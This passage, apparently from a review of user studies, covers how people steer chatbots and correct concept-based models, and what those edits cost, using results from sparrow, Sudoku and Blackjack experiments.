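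*Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies steering to personal preferences, such as for cheap or luxurious restaurants. Fourteen people tried three ways of setting the steering strength: a slider, a calibration step in which they repeatedly chose the answer they preferred, and a system that adjusted itself to the tone of their replies. The results suggest that steering can match preferences better than prompting alone when the chatbot knows nothing about the user yet. Participants differed in how much control they wanted. Bo and colleagues steered only one preference at a time, because too much steering makes the model unstable.

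### What corrections cost, and when people stop

These studies give more data on how many edits people made than on how long the edits took. In the sparrow study, people who could edit the concepts made an average of 9.6 edits each over ten photos, but the number varied widely, with a standard deviation of 11.0. They scored 83%, against 82% for people who could only look at the concepts. If that difference is real, about ten edits per person produced 0.1 more correct answers.

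Collins and colleagues note that annotators take substantially more time when asked for probabilities, and suggest asking for them only where they are likely to help. InterFair users have to repeat almost the same feedback for every biography with the same fault, because the system doesn't retain it.

The number of checks worth making also depends on the model. On Skirzyński and colleagues' Sudoku boards, checking all 27 concepts took more effort than it was worth with the CBM. With a CEM, the score after deducting effort was still rising at 27 checks, where it reached 86.1%, compared with 80.5% for up to three checks. A user has no obvious way to tell which kind of model they have.

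There is some evidence that people learn where to intervene. In Blackjack, players made fewer edits to concepts the model had got right as the games went on, but continued to make about two edits at a time to concepts it had got wrong. Furby and colleagues interpret this as a sign that players had learned how the model worked, but can't rule out that the novelty had worn off.

Stopping early can also be sensible, since a person who already knows that an email is fraudulent gains nothing by correcting the remaining concepts. The opposite mistake is to keep correcting concepts until the model agrees. In Blackjack, players' moves matched the model's initial recommendation in 77% of the cases they edited and its final recommendation in 83%. Some players may have learned from the new recommendation, but others may have adjusted the concepts until the model recommended the move they already wanted.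 The two look much the same to the player, and neither Furby and colleagues nor Bogani and colleagues told people during the task which of their answers were right.
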